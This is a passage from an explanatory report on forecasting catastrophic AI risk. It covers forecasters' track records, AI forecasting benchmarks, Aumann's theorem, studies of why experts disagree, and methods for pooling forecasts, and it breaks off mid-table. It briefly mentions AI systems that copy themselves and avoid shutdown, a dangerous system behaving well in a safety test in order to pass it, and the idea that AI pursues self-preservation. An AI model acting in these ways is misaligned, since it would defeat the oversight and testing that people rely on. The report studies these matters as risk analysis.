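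The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. LEAP's experts had disagreed about how likely such a solution was by 2040, with a lower quartile of 30% and an upper quartile of 81%. If the solution holds up, it favors a forecaster who said 81% over one who said 30% by only 2.7 to 1, so even a spectacular event can be fairly weak evidence about who forecasts better.

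### Being right about capabilities and being right about harm

An estimate of catastrophic risk combines at least two judgments: how capable AI will become and how likely AI of that capability is to cause a catastrophe. Forecasters' track records so far mostly test the first judgment.

LEAP's median expert put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. Without a scenario, the median was 5%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Suppose Ana gives these same three estimates. If she learns that progress will be rapid, she should raise her estimate from 5% to 10%. Suppose Ben says 0.1% in every scenario because he thinks society will keep even very capable AI under control, so the same news shouldn't change his estimate. Even if he was as wrong as Ana about the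 speed of progress, that error didn't affect his estimate of the risk.

So underestimating progress shows that someone underestimated the risk only if their risk estimate depends on progress, and researchers can ask forecasters whether it does. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* did this with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. An expert who gave those answers and then learned that models had the abilities should multiply her estimate by five without waiting for an epidemic. But nobody has tested whether 1.5% is the right estimate once models have those abilities.

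A few scored questions are more closely related to harm. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy, and both levels rose. The level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats also rose, though the median forecast was only 30%. Many forecasters had doubted that models could give meaningful help to people with little training. Still, these levels reflect a company's view of how dangerous its models could be, which is very different from a count of victims.

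AI can also become more capable without having the effects people expected. Todd thinks he and most other forecasters were right to predict that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, even though it improved faster than they expected. Anyone who predicted that models this capable would soon cause a major disaster has also lost some credibility, though not much if they gave it only a small chance.

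Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with excellent records on AI have mostly shown skill at predicting the technology. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, correctly predicted in his essay *What 2026 Looks Like* that text predictors would become chatbots and then agents, and roughly how much computing power the largest training run of 2024 would use. The essay's political and cultural predictions mostly failed. People who extrapolated straight lines on logarithmic graphs predicted capabilities well, but there is no similar trend to extrapolate for how governments will react to a dangerous model.

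The same doubt applies to company leaders, who do well in Todd's comparison. They know what their laboratories are about to release, which must help them forecast the next year, but it gives them much less of an advantage in forecasting whether society will control AI in 2050.

### How many questions it would take

Suppose Ana gives each of a long series of unlikely events a 2% chance, while Ben gives each a 0.1% chance. A reader who starts with no preference between them wants odds of 20 to 1 before trusting one over the other.

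Each time an event happens, the odds in Ana's favor go up by a factor of 0.02/0.001 = 20. Each time one doesn't, they are multiplied by 0.98/0.999 = 0.981. It is easier to add natural logarithms than to multiply, so an event counts for +3.00 and a non-event for −0.0192. If Ana is right, 2% of the events happen, and the average gain per question is

0.02 × 3.00 − 0.98 × 0.0192 = 0.0411.

The logarithm of 20 is also 3.00, so she needs 3.00/0.0411, or about 73 independent questions. If Ben is right, the average is

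0.001 × 3.00 − 0.999 × 0.0192 = −0.0162,

and he needs about 185 questions. Ben needs more because his case depends on events not happening, and each non-event favors him only slightly.

The average evidence reaches 20 to 1 at these numbers, but the actual result depends a lot on luck, as the possible outcomes of 73 questions show.

| Events in 73 questions | What the record supports | Chance if Ana is right | Chance if Ben is right |
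|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ben, by 4 to 1 | 23% | 93% |
| 1 | Ana, by 5 to 1 | 34% | 7% |
| 2 | Ana, by about 100 to 1 | 25% | 0.2% |
| 3 or more | Ana, by at least 2,000 to 1 | 18% | less than 0.01% |

Even if Ana is right, 73 questions have only a 43% chance of producing the two events she needs. They have a 23% chance of producing none, in which case the record favors Ben.

With the tournament's actual medians for extinction by 2100, 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters, the calculation gives 83 questions if the experts are right and 160 if the superforecasters are. But nobody could score the forecasts after an extinction. We can observe survival, but it favors the lower forecast only slightly. The median forecasts for extinction by 2050 were 1.1% for the experts and 0.03% for the superforecasters, so survival to 2050 would favor the superforecasters by 0.9997/0.989, or about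 1.01 to 1.

Questions about lesser events could provide a longer series of results, if the events are similar enough to a catastrophe and independent of each other. The four AI results from the tournament show how hard it is to find independent questions. If one cause decides the answers to 20 questions, they may provide little more evidence than one question would.

The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. A "yes" would favor the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favor the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (99% against 91%). The institute also plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views of long-run risk.

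There is little evidence about longer horizons. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, considers even excellent forecasters an imperfect fit for long-term questions. *Long range subjective probability* set out to score forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 and that could not be fully checked until 2022. To give the forecasters a "sporting chance", the researchers chose subjects that change slowly: national borders and which countries have nuclear weapons. AI changes much faster, so even excellent results on those subjects would not show that anyone can forecast AI in 2100.

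### AI systems as forecasters

Language models have also had a measured forecasting record since 2024. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores their predictions of future events as the outcomes become known. It began with 1,000 questions and compared the models with superforecasters and members of the public. The superforecasters were the most accurate in the first results. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports a later update in which the superforecasters were still ahead and GPT-4.5 was the best model.

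In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had caught up. The best, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. A test found no significant difference between its accuracy and the superforecasters' (p = 0.41), but this does not prove that they are equally accurate. The institute says the confidence intervals are more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

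This happened sooner than most people expected. When LEAP asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial stake, raised several objections in *Not So Fast*. The human scores come from a single round in 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. They normally discuss questions and revise their answers, which improves accuracy. The AI systems now answer different questions, so the benchmark must adjust scores for difficulty. The institute admits that this comparison gets less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

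On the other hand, a reader of an earlier ForecastBench update pointed out that the benchmark compares a single model with the median of a group of superforecasters. Since medians are usually more accurate than individuals, models may have overtaken the typical superforecaster earlier.

Good Judgment's most serious objection is that models can copy market prices, because some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets and the models see the current price. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) checked the forecasters with enough resolved market questions and found that 442 had done worse than the price they were given. None had clearly done better, after allowing for the chance that some of the 527 forecasters tested would look good by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

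On market questions, neither the best AI nor the best humans have shown that they know more than the market. That needn't matter to someone who only wants an accurate forecast, but it matters for AI catastrophe, where there is no reliable price to copy because a trader who wins a bet on extinction can't collect.

Other contests also suggest that AI forecasters are good. In August 2026 they held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting competition, including first place. The forecaster Robert de Neufville had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he says he has changed his mind. He works with an AI forecasting company, but he cautions that such results are more like exhibition matches than strict tests. He sees AI's main advantage as its ability to do a week's research in half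 an hour and base nearly every part of a forecast on historical rates and detailed analysis, but there are no historical rates for extinction.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026), an essay based partly on conversations with the institute's staff, Scott Alexander accepts that AI now equals or beats top humans on ordinary questions. He asks how quickly that skill fades on other kinds, such as conditional questions, for example how likely a market crash is if a certain party wins an election. About a year earlier, the institute had found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions, and the people Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on them.

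Causal questions are harder still. A party might win an election because the economy is bad, and then govern during a bad economy it didn't cause. Researchers can't rerun an election to find out, so the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

Alexander's third kind is about AI itself. Good human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, a few months before it apparently did. Some of the experts Alexander mentions don't think AI is especially hard to forecast. But forecasts of AI catastrophe are about AI, and those most useful to a government are conditional or causal, so ForecastBench is least informative about the questions that matter most here.

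### AI forecasts of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a public dashboard, launched in September 2026, on which AI models make new forecasts of catastrophes every week. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and gives a probability with a short explanation and its main sources. The dashboard reports the median forecast of four models. At launch, these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

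The table compares the launch forecasts with the median forecasts of LEAP's experts, who answered similar questions a few months earlier. A catastrophe means the death of at least 10% of humanity.

| Event | AIRO | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
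| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The models were more worried than the experts, and the difference is mostly about AI. Subtracting the AI forecast for 2050 from the forecast for any cause leaves about 2.5% for the models and 2.2% for the experts. (Medians don't subtract exactly, so this is only a rough guide.)

The models also disagreed with each other. For an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%, a factor of about five in odds. The median of the four forecasts was 6%, which is the average of the middle two. Neither of those can have been above 7.5%, so neither was below 4.5%. Three of the models were therefore fairly close together, and Opus 5 was slightly below the human experts.

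AIRO also includes conditional questions. Each model forecasts how capable the best AI will be in six months, and then how the risk would change if progress were faster than expected. When the models assumed capability would reach the 75th percentile of their own forecasts, their forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. These questions could help show how much risk estimates depend on AI progress, but they rely on conditional reasoning, which models were recently bad at.

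Language models' forecasts may not add anything to the human ones, because the models learn from largely the same human writing, and AIRO's models can also look up what experts have said. If a model finds the experts' estimate and adjusts it a little, averaging the two counts the experts twice. Kauk's survey of language models raised the same problem.

Adding more models of the same kind doesn't help much. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.8, the average of four has 85% of the error variance of one, which makes it about as good as 1.2 independent forecasters. Nobody can measure this correlation for forecasts of catastrophe until there are outcomes to compare them with. But only two companies made the four models, which is a reason to expect it to be high.

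A forecast can still be useful if it isn't independent. A model that has read the same arguments as the experts might weigh them better or notice a mistake they all missed. Its forecast would then deserve weight because of its reasoning, and readers can check the explanation that comes with it. Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra give different forecasts, so the models don't all repeat one published number. The difference could reflect different analysis, but it could also reflect differences in how the two companies train their models to talk about AI risk.

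One partial test would be to block a model's access to published risk estimates and see how much its forecast changes. A large change would suggest that the model had been copying them, but a small one would be harder to interpret because the model may have learned the estimates in training.

AIRO may also build up its own track record, because it includes smaller harms that could happen within a few years, with thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. But most of the questions will probably resolve as "no", which is little evidence about whose low probabilities are right. The weekly updates don't solve this, because 52 forecasts of the same event are all scored against a single outcome.

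## Why experts disagree and whether discussion brings them closer

Experts can disagree because one has evidence that the other lacks. Sharing it should bring them closer, and a good pooling rule can combine what each knows. But experts can also disagree after seeing the same evidence, because they started from different probabilities or interpret the evidence differently. Discussion may then not narrow the gap, and pooling gives a compromise between their views without adding knowledge.

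### When disagreement should disappear

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that, under certain conditions, people can't disagree once their opinions are common knowledge. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* states the theorem for rational people who update by Bayes' rule and start with identical priors, the probabilities they held before seeing any evidence. If their current probabilities and their rationality are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that Ana knows Ben's number, Ben knows that she knows it, she knows that he knows this, and so on without end.

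In the proof, Ana's information sorts the possible situations into groups, and she knows which group she is in but not which situation within it. Ben's information sorts them into different groups. If both numbers are common knowledge, there is a set of situations that can be divided completely into groups where Ana would say a, and also into groups where Ben would say b. The shared prior gives the event a single probability within that set. Averaging over Ana's groups shows that this probability is a, and averaging over Ben's shows that it is b, so a and b are equal.

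Suppose Ana and Ben both start with a 10% probability of catastrophe. Ana finds evidence nine times as likely if a catastrophe is coming, which takes her to 50%. Ben separately finds evidence nine times as likely if one isn't, which takes him to 1.2%. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, they can combine them by exchanging only their new probabilities. Ben knows that Ana started at 10%, so he can work out from her 50% how strong her evidence is, and she can do the same with his 1.2%. Both then return to 10%.

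Suppose Ana puts the chance of a catastrophe at 50% and Ben puts it at 1%. Both then learn something that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Ana rises to 75% and Ben to 2.9%, and her odds are still 99 times his. Overwhelming evidence would take both of them close to 0% or 100%, but nobody has evidence that strong about 2100.

When experts have different models of how AI systems behave, seeing the same evidence can even widen the gap between their forecasts. For example, an AI system might behave well in a safety test. Ben thinks good behavior is twice as likely if the system is safe, so he halves his odds of a catastrophe. Ana thinks a dangerous system would behave just as well in order to pass, so she doesn't change hers. In Aumann's theorem, this counts as a difference in priors, because a prior includes how likely each piece of evidence is under each outcome.

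If two people know each other's forecasts and still disagree, one of the theorem's assumptions must be false. *The Unilateralist's Curse* calls identical priors the most doubtful assumption and says that honest estimates are also hard to make common knowledge. The theorem doesn't show which assumption fails for AI risk, but two studies that brought the disagreeing sides together give some clues.

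### Two attempts at persuasion

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and AI experts disagreed about as much after four months of discussion as before, despite prizes for persuasive arguments. The experts' general pessimism explains only part of the gap on AI risk. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9%. The experts' odds were 2.5 times the superforecasters' for a catastrophe from any cause, but about six times for one caused by AI.

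Some participants blamed uneven engagement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes several complaints. Damien Laird wrote that teams posted fewer comments and messages as the tournament went on. Peter McCluskey didn't notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise. He also admitted he had been unprepared to argue that AI was underhyped, because he had mostly forgotten that smart people disagreed. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never met the arguments about AI extinction before and had too little time to absorb them.

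The Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2023 study partly to test these criticisms. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and given good reasons. It also recruited 11 concerned domain experts whom it expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them.

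The project ran for eight weeks in April and May. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century might be the most important one, and most of them attended three question sessions with AI risk experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarize the other's view. The table shows the participants' forecasts of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100.

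| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

CSET gives 25% and 0.1% as these two groups' forecasts. Those numbers match the starting medians, so CSET seems to be quoting forecasts from before the discussion.

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points. In odds, it fell from a factor of 333 to a factor of 208, a reduction of only 8% on a logarithmic scale. At the end, every sceptic's forecast was still below every concerned participant's.

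Arguments don't seem to have caused most of this small movement. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

Experts in other fields can be stubborn in this way too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of researchers who had worked with a scientific opponent. When asked whether either side had changed its beliefs, about 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

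### Whether the two sides understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. The first was that the two sides had not engaged with each other's arguments. In a final survey, each side listed the other's three best arguments, and these largely matched the ones the other side gave for itself. The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The concerned participants argued that progress is fast, that nobody knows how to give AI safe goals, and that companies have reasons to cut corners.

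People can summarize an argument without fully grasping it, and some participants still felt misunderstood. But the sceptics had spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, so lack of exposure is a poor explanation for their 0.12% forecast.

### Looking for evidence that would settle it

The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. To test it, participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers might bring the two sides closer. The participants then forecast the answers to the most promising ones and said how a "yes" by 2030 would change their forecast of an existential catastrophe.

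The best crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. It ranked first for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The table shows the answers of a pair in the middle of the results, under the pseudonyms the study gave them.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
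|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, forecast today | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
| Chance that METR finds them | 15% | 31.5% | |

If METR finds the abilities, the two will disagree more, and if it doesn't, they will disagree less. The study combined their chances for METR's finding with a logarithmic pool, which gives 22%. Weighting the two gaps by that figure gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, one point less than today's. (The study says 1.2 points, apparently because it measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale.)

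Yael doesn't expect even this much convergence. Using her own 31.5% probability that METR will find the abilities, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because a coherent forecaster can't expect her forecast to rise or fall on average. Using Blake's 15%, it is 20.9 points, because Blake thinks the abilities probably won't appear and Yael will have to lower her forecast. The expected convergence therefore comes from their disagreement about what METR will find. If they agreed on that probability, they would expect no change in the gap.

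A similar constraint applies to the median sceptic, who puts the risk at about 0.1%. That estimate could later rise above 1%, but the sceptic can't consistently give this more than a 10% chance, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

Several popular questions were useless as cruxes. Learning whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030 would not change the median forecast in either group, and neither would learning whether the government would require safety testing.

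For each group, the most informative question about events by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate of AI risk from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change their estimates at all. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried.

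Another of Aumann's assumptions seems to fail here. His theorem requires each person to assume that the other's opinion comes from sound reasoning, but these participants mostly trusted the reasoning of their own side. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would shift their views when someone they trust has a change of mind, because it suggests that strong new evidence has appeared.

### A thousand years instead of 77

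The third explanation was that the groups had different long-term expectations. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the human population, or push average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. The groups' medians on this question were much closer than their medians for existential catastrophe.

| Period | Concerned participants | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
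| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The medians for the three periods don't have to add up to the total. Rosenberg and colleagues emphasize that the concerned group expects most of the danger this century, while the sceptics spread it over the whole millennium. But widening the definition of harm narrows the gap between the groups more than extending the period does. The wider definition cuts the ratio of their odds from 208 to about 6.5 for the period before 2100, and extending the period to 1,000 years cuts it further to 1.6. The sceptics gave a 4% chance that misuse of AI would cause a large drop in well-being by 2100, compared with the concerned group's 2%.

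The disagreement is sharpest under a narrower definition. For AI that intentionally causes human extinction by 2100, the medians were 12% and 0.02%. When the study asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity, the medians were still 32% and 1%, so the difficulty of killing the last few survivors can't account for all of the disagreement.

Both groups thought powerful AI was likely by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by then, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics said 2450. After AI reached that level of mental work, the sceptics expected robots to lag behind, some important tasks to keep needing people, and businesses to adopt the technology slowly. They also thought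 people might decide not to use it widely.

The study's fourth explanation was a difference in worldview. Both sides accept that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagree about which claim is extraordinary. The sceptics think it is the claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old will die out within decades, while the concerned participants think it is the claim that humans will survive alongside something much smarter than they are. Each side multiplies the probabilities of all the steps needed for the outcome it finds extraordinary, which is extinction for the sceptics and survival for the concerned participants. These starting points are priors in Aumann's sense, and eight weeks of discussion hardly changed them.

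The study can't show where the worldviews came from, though Rosenberg and colleagues mention training, personality and social incentives as possibilities. They chose all 22 participants for their views, so the results may not apply to experts with less settled opinions.

### Whether sceptics know less about AI safety

Some researchers suspect that many experts dismiss AI risk because they don't know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in AI. He found two clusters of beliefs. Some respondents saw AI as a tool people can control, and others saw future AI as an agent that may escape control.

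The people who saw AI as a tool tended to know less about safety research. Among respondents who knew "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Only 21% of respondents knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to preserve themselves and acquire resources. The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term, but the true share was higher.

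People more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to believe that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Their concern could also explain their familiarity, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read safety research.

The sample makes this second interpretation more plausible. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied. Around 9% of respondents were safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship that also funded the survey. Based on the survey's averages, being a safety researcher had a correlation of roughly −0.4 with thinking the risks are overstated. If it also had a correlation of 0.55 with knowing the concept, this small group could produce the whole −0.23 correlation, even if knowledge made no difference among everyone else.

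Field also randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts to read. Three were warnings about dangerous technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. None clearly changed respondents' views, but a few minutes of reading is a weak test, and only 87 people got past that part of the survey. Sceptics in the 2023 study had far more exposure and changed their views about as little, though most of them were superforecasters, not AI researchers. Some AI researchers might worry more if they knew the field better, but neither study shows this.

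### Facts, causes or values

In *Why They Disagree* (first posted in December 2025 and revised in September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong analyzed 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, many of them with AI researchers and executives. They used language models to break each guest's argument into premises, then compare optimistic and pessimistic arguments to find the claims on which they first diverged.

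| Type of claim | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is desirable | 16.6% | 11.1% |

These figures are for arguments about existential risk, and disputes over definitions make up most of the rest. The guests talked about current facts more than anything else, but current facts made up a much smaller share of their disagreements than of their discussion. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and roughly agree on what today's AI can do. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

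The analysis covers the reasons speakers gave, which may not be the ones that convinced them. The language models also supplied premises that speakers had left unsaid, including 42.5% of all the value judgments. Two human reviewers checked 200 extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but this check didn't cover the later sorting of disagreements. The 7,526 conflicting pairs that were compared reuse the same 193 conclusions, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent pairs would.

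Still, the result fits the 2023 study, where both sides feared extinction but had different models of how AI would develop. Koçak and colleagues hope that research can narrow causal disagreements. That is reasonable in general, but the best crux in the 2023 study suggests that progress will be slow here. If only a fifth of root disagreements are about present facts, we can't expect sharing more facts to close most of the gap.

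### Pooling the parts of a forecast

If experts disagree for several reasons, averaging their overall forecasts hides which reason matters. A reader can instead split the forecast into parts and pool each part separately. For a set of scenarios that covers every possibility exactly once,

P(catastrophe) = sum of P(scenario) × P(catastrophe in that scenario).

Two of the parts can come from LEAP's median expert, who put the chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the Forecasting Research Institute's slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and in the rapid scenario it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The published summary gives no figure for moderate progress, so the table below uses an assumed 5%.

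| Chance of slow, moderate and rapid progress | Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|
| 50%, 40%, 10% | 0.5 × 2% + 0.4 × 5% + 0.1 × 10% = 4.0% |
| 27%, 50%, 23% | 5.3% |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 7.7% |

The 23% in the second row is the forecast of panelists' votes from *Introducing LEAP*, so it is only a rough substitute for a probability.

The answer stays between 2% and 10% whatever the weights. Two people who accept these conditional forecasts can therefore differ by at most a factor of 5.4 in odds, even if one is certain of slow progress and the other of rapid progress. The groups in the 2023 study differed by a factor of 208. Those groups were forecasting a rarer outcome, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that they mostly disagreed about what would happen within a scenario.

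LEAP's published medians don't show how much the experts disagree within each scenario, but the experts' written comments give some idea of what they disagree about. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether any disaster would kill as much as a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

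An invented example shows how splitting a forecast can locate a disagreement:

| | Ana | Ben | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 60% | 10% | 13.5 |
| Catastrophe if progress is rapid | 20% | 1% | 25 |
| Catastrophe if it is not | 2% | 0.1% | 20 |
| Catastrophe overall | 12.8% | 0.19% | 77 |

Once Ana and Ben know how fast AI has progressed, the ratio between their odds will fall from 77 to 25 or 20. The rest of the gap comes from their disagreement about how society would cope, which knowing the pace of AI progress can't resolve.

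The average of the two overall forecasts is 6.5%, but averaging each part separately and then combining the averages gives 35% × 10.5% + 65% × 1.05% = 4.4%. As in the simulation from the Future Fund competition, the 4.4% is too low because averaging the parts separately doesn't account for the same person being more worried about both. If each person's answers follow from one worldview, averaging the overall forecasts is better.

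Separate pooling makes more sense if the reader trusts different people on different parts. Suppose Ana has a much better record on AI progress, but nobody has a useful record on catastrophes. The reader could adopt her 60% chance of rapid progress and still average the two catastrophe forecasts for each scenario, so that Ana gets no extra influence where her record doesn't help. This gives 60% × 10.5% + 40% × 1.05% = 6.7%.

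Conditional forecasts also have weaknesses. In the 2023 study, concerned participants estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe if AI had caused two separate disasters with rising death tolls by 2030. Their median was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour. Many also said new AI policies would hardly change their forecasts, yet some lowered their forecasts during the study because of policy news.

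Researchers can check some conditional forecasts within a few years. LEAP's median expert expected Americans to report $31 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2026 if AI progressed rapidly, and $25 billion if it progressed slowly. For 2031, the figures were $70 billion and $46 billion. Once it is clear which scenario has happened, researchers can score the forecasts for that scenario, but not those for the other.

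### Finding the uncertain steps in a model of cybercrime

Cybercrime is also the subject of a more detailed attempt to split a forecast into parts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* calculates the expected yearly damage from a type of attack as

number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack.

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances for each step, because an attack fails if any necessary step fails. An attacker might have to get into a network, run malicious software there and then lock the victim's files. For each step, experts estimate the chance of success given that the previous one succeeded.

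Nine cybersecurity experts worked through a model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. They estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI able to solve increasingly difficult tasks from security benchmarks. After the first round, superforecasters led a discussion of where the experts disagreed, and the experts then estimated each factor again.

The experts' estimates of how many criminals would launch AI-assisted attacks, how many attempts they would make and how much damage they would do varied much more than their estimates of the chance that an attack would succeed. The estimates also varied more for harder benchmark tasks, as you would expect when people have to imagine AI well beyond what they have seen.

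Comparing logarithms is fairer than comparing raw variances, and it also turns the product into a sum. If the experts' answers on different factors are uncorrelated, the variances of the logarithms simply add up to the variance for the total. The numbers below are invented:

| Factor | Standard deviation between experts, in factors of ten | Variance | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 0.50 | 0.25 | 48% |
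| Attacks per attacker | 0.30 | 0.09 | 17% |
| Chance of success | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 4% |
| Damage per successful attack | 0.40 | 0.16 | 31% |

Settling the number of attackers would reduce the standard deviation of the total by 28%, compared with only 2% for settling the chance of success. With numbers like these, a government would learn more about the overall risk by studying criminals' behavior than by running another test of what AI can do.

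To avoid mixing different people's answers, each run of the model's simulation picks one expert at random and uses that expert's answers for every factor. Someone who is pessimistic about several factors therefore remains pessimistic about all of them. The result is a linear pool of the experts' overall forecasts, but a reader can still see which factors the experts disagree on.

Even so, the paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, and argues that publishing them helps experts see where they disagree. The paper could also start from records of past attacks, which give the experts a common baseline before they consider AI. A model of extinction risk from AI could have the same structure, but the experts would have no such records, and their different priors would affect almost every factor.

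## How the method of combining changes a decision

Suppose a government can build a safeguard that costs 1 unit and cuts the chance of a 100-unit loss by a fifth. If the chance of the loss is p, the safeguard reduces the expected loss by

0.2 × p × 100 = 20p.

It is worth building when 20p is more than 1, so when p is above 5%.

The two groups in the 2023 study gave forecasts of 20% and 0.12%. The safeguard would save 4 units if 20% is right and 0.024 units if 0.12% is right. The arithmetic mean of the forecasts is 10.1%, at which the safeguard would save 2.01 units, so the government should build it. The logarithmic pool of the same forecasts is 1.7%, at which the safeguard would save only 0.34 units, so the government should not build it.

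A government that keeps the whole range, from 0.12% to 20%, gets no single answer from expected values, because building is better only if the probability is above 5%. If it decides to change nothing unless every forecast favors the change, it will not build. But the same policy would keep a similar safeguard that already existed and needed 1 unit to renew, so the decision would depend on whether the government already had the safeguard.

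### Two rules for deciding from a range

Other rules give an answer without choosing one probability. The two below start from the expected total cost of each option, which is the price of the safeguard plus the expected loss.

| | If the chance is 20% | If the chance is 0.12% |
|---|---|---|
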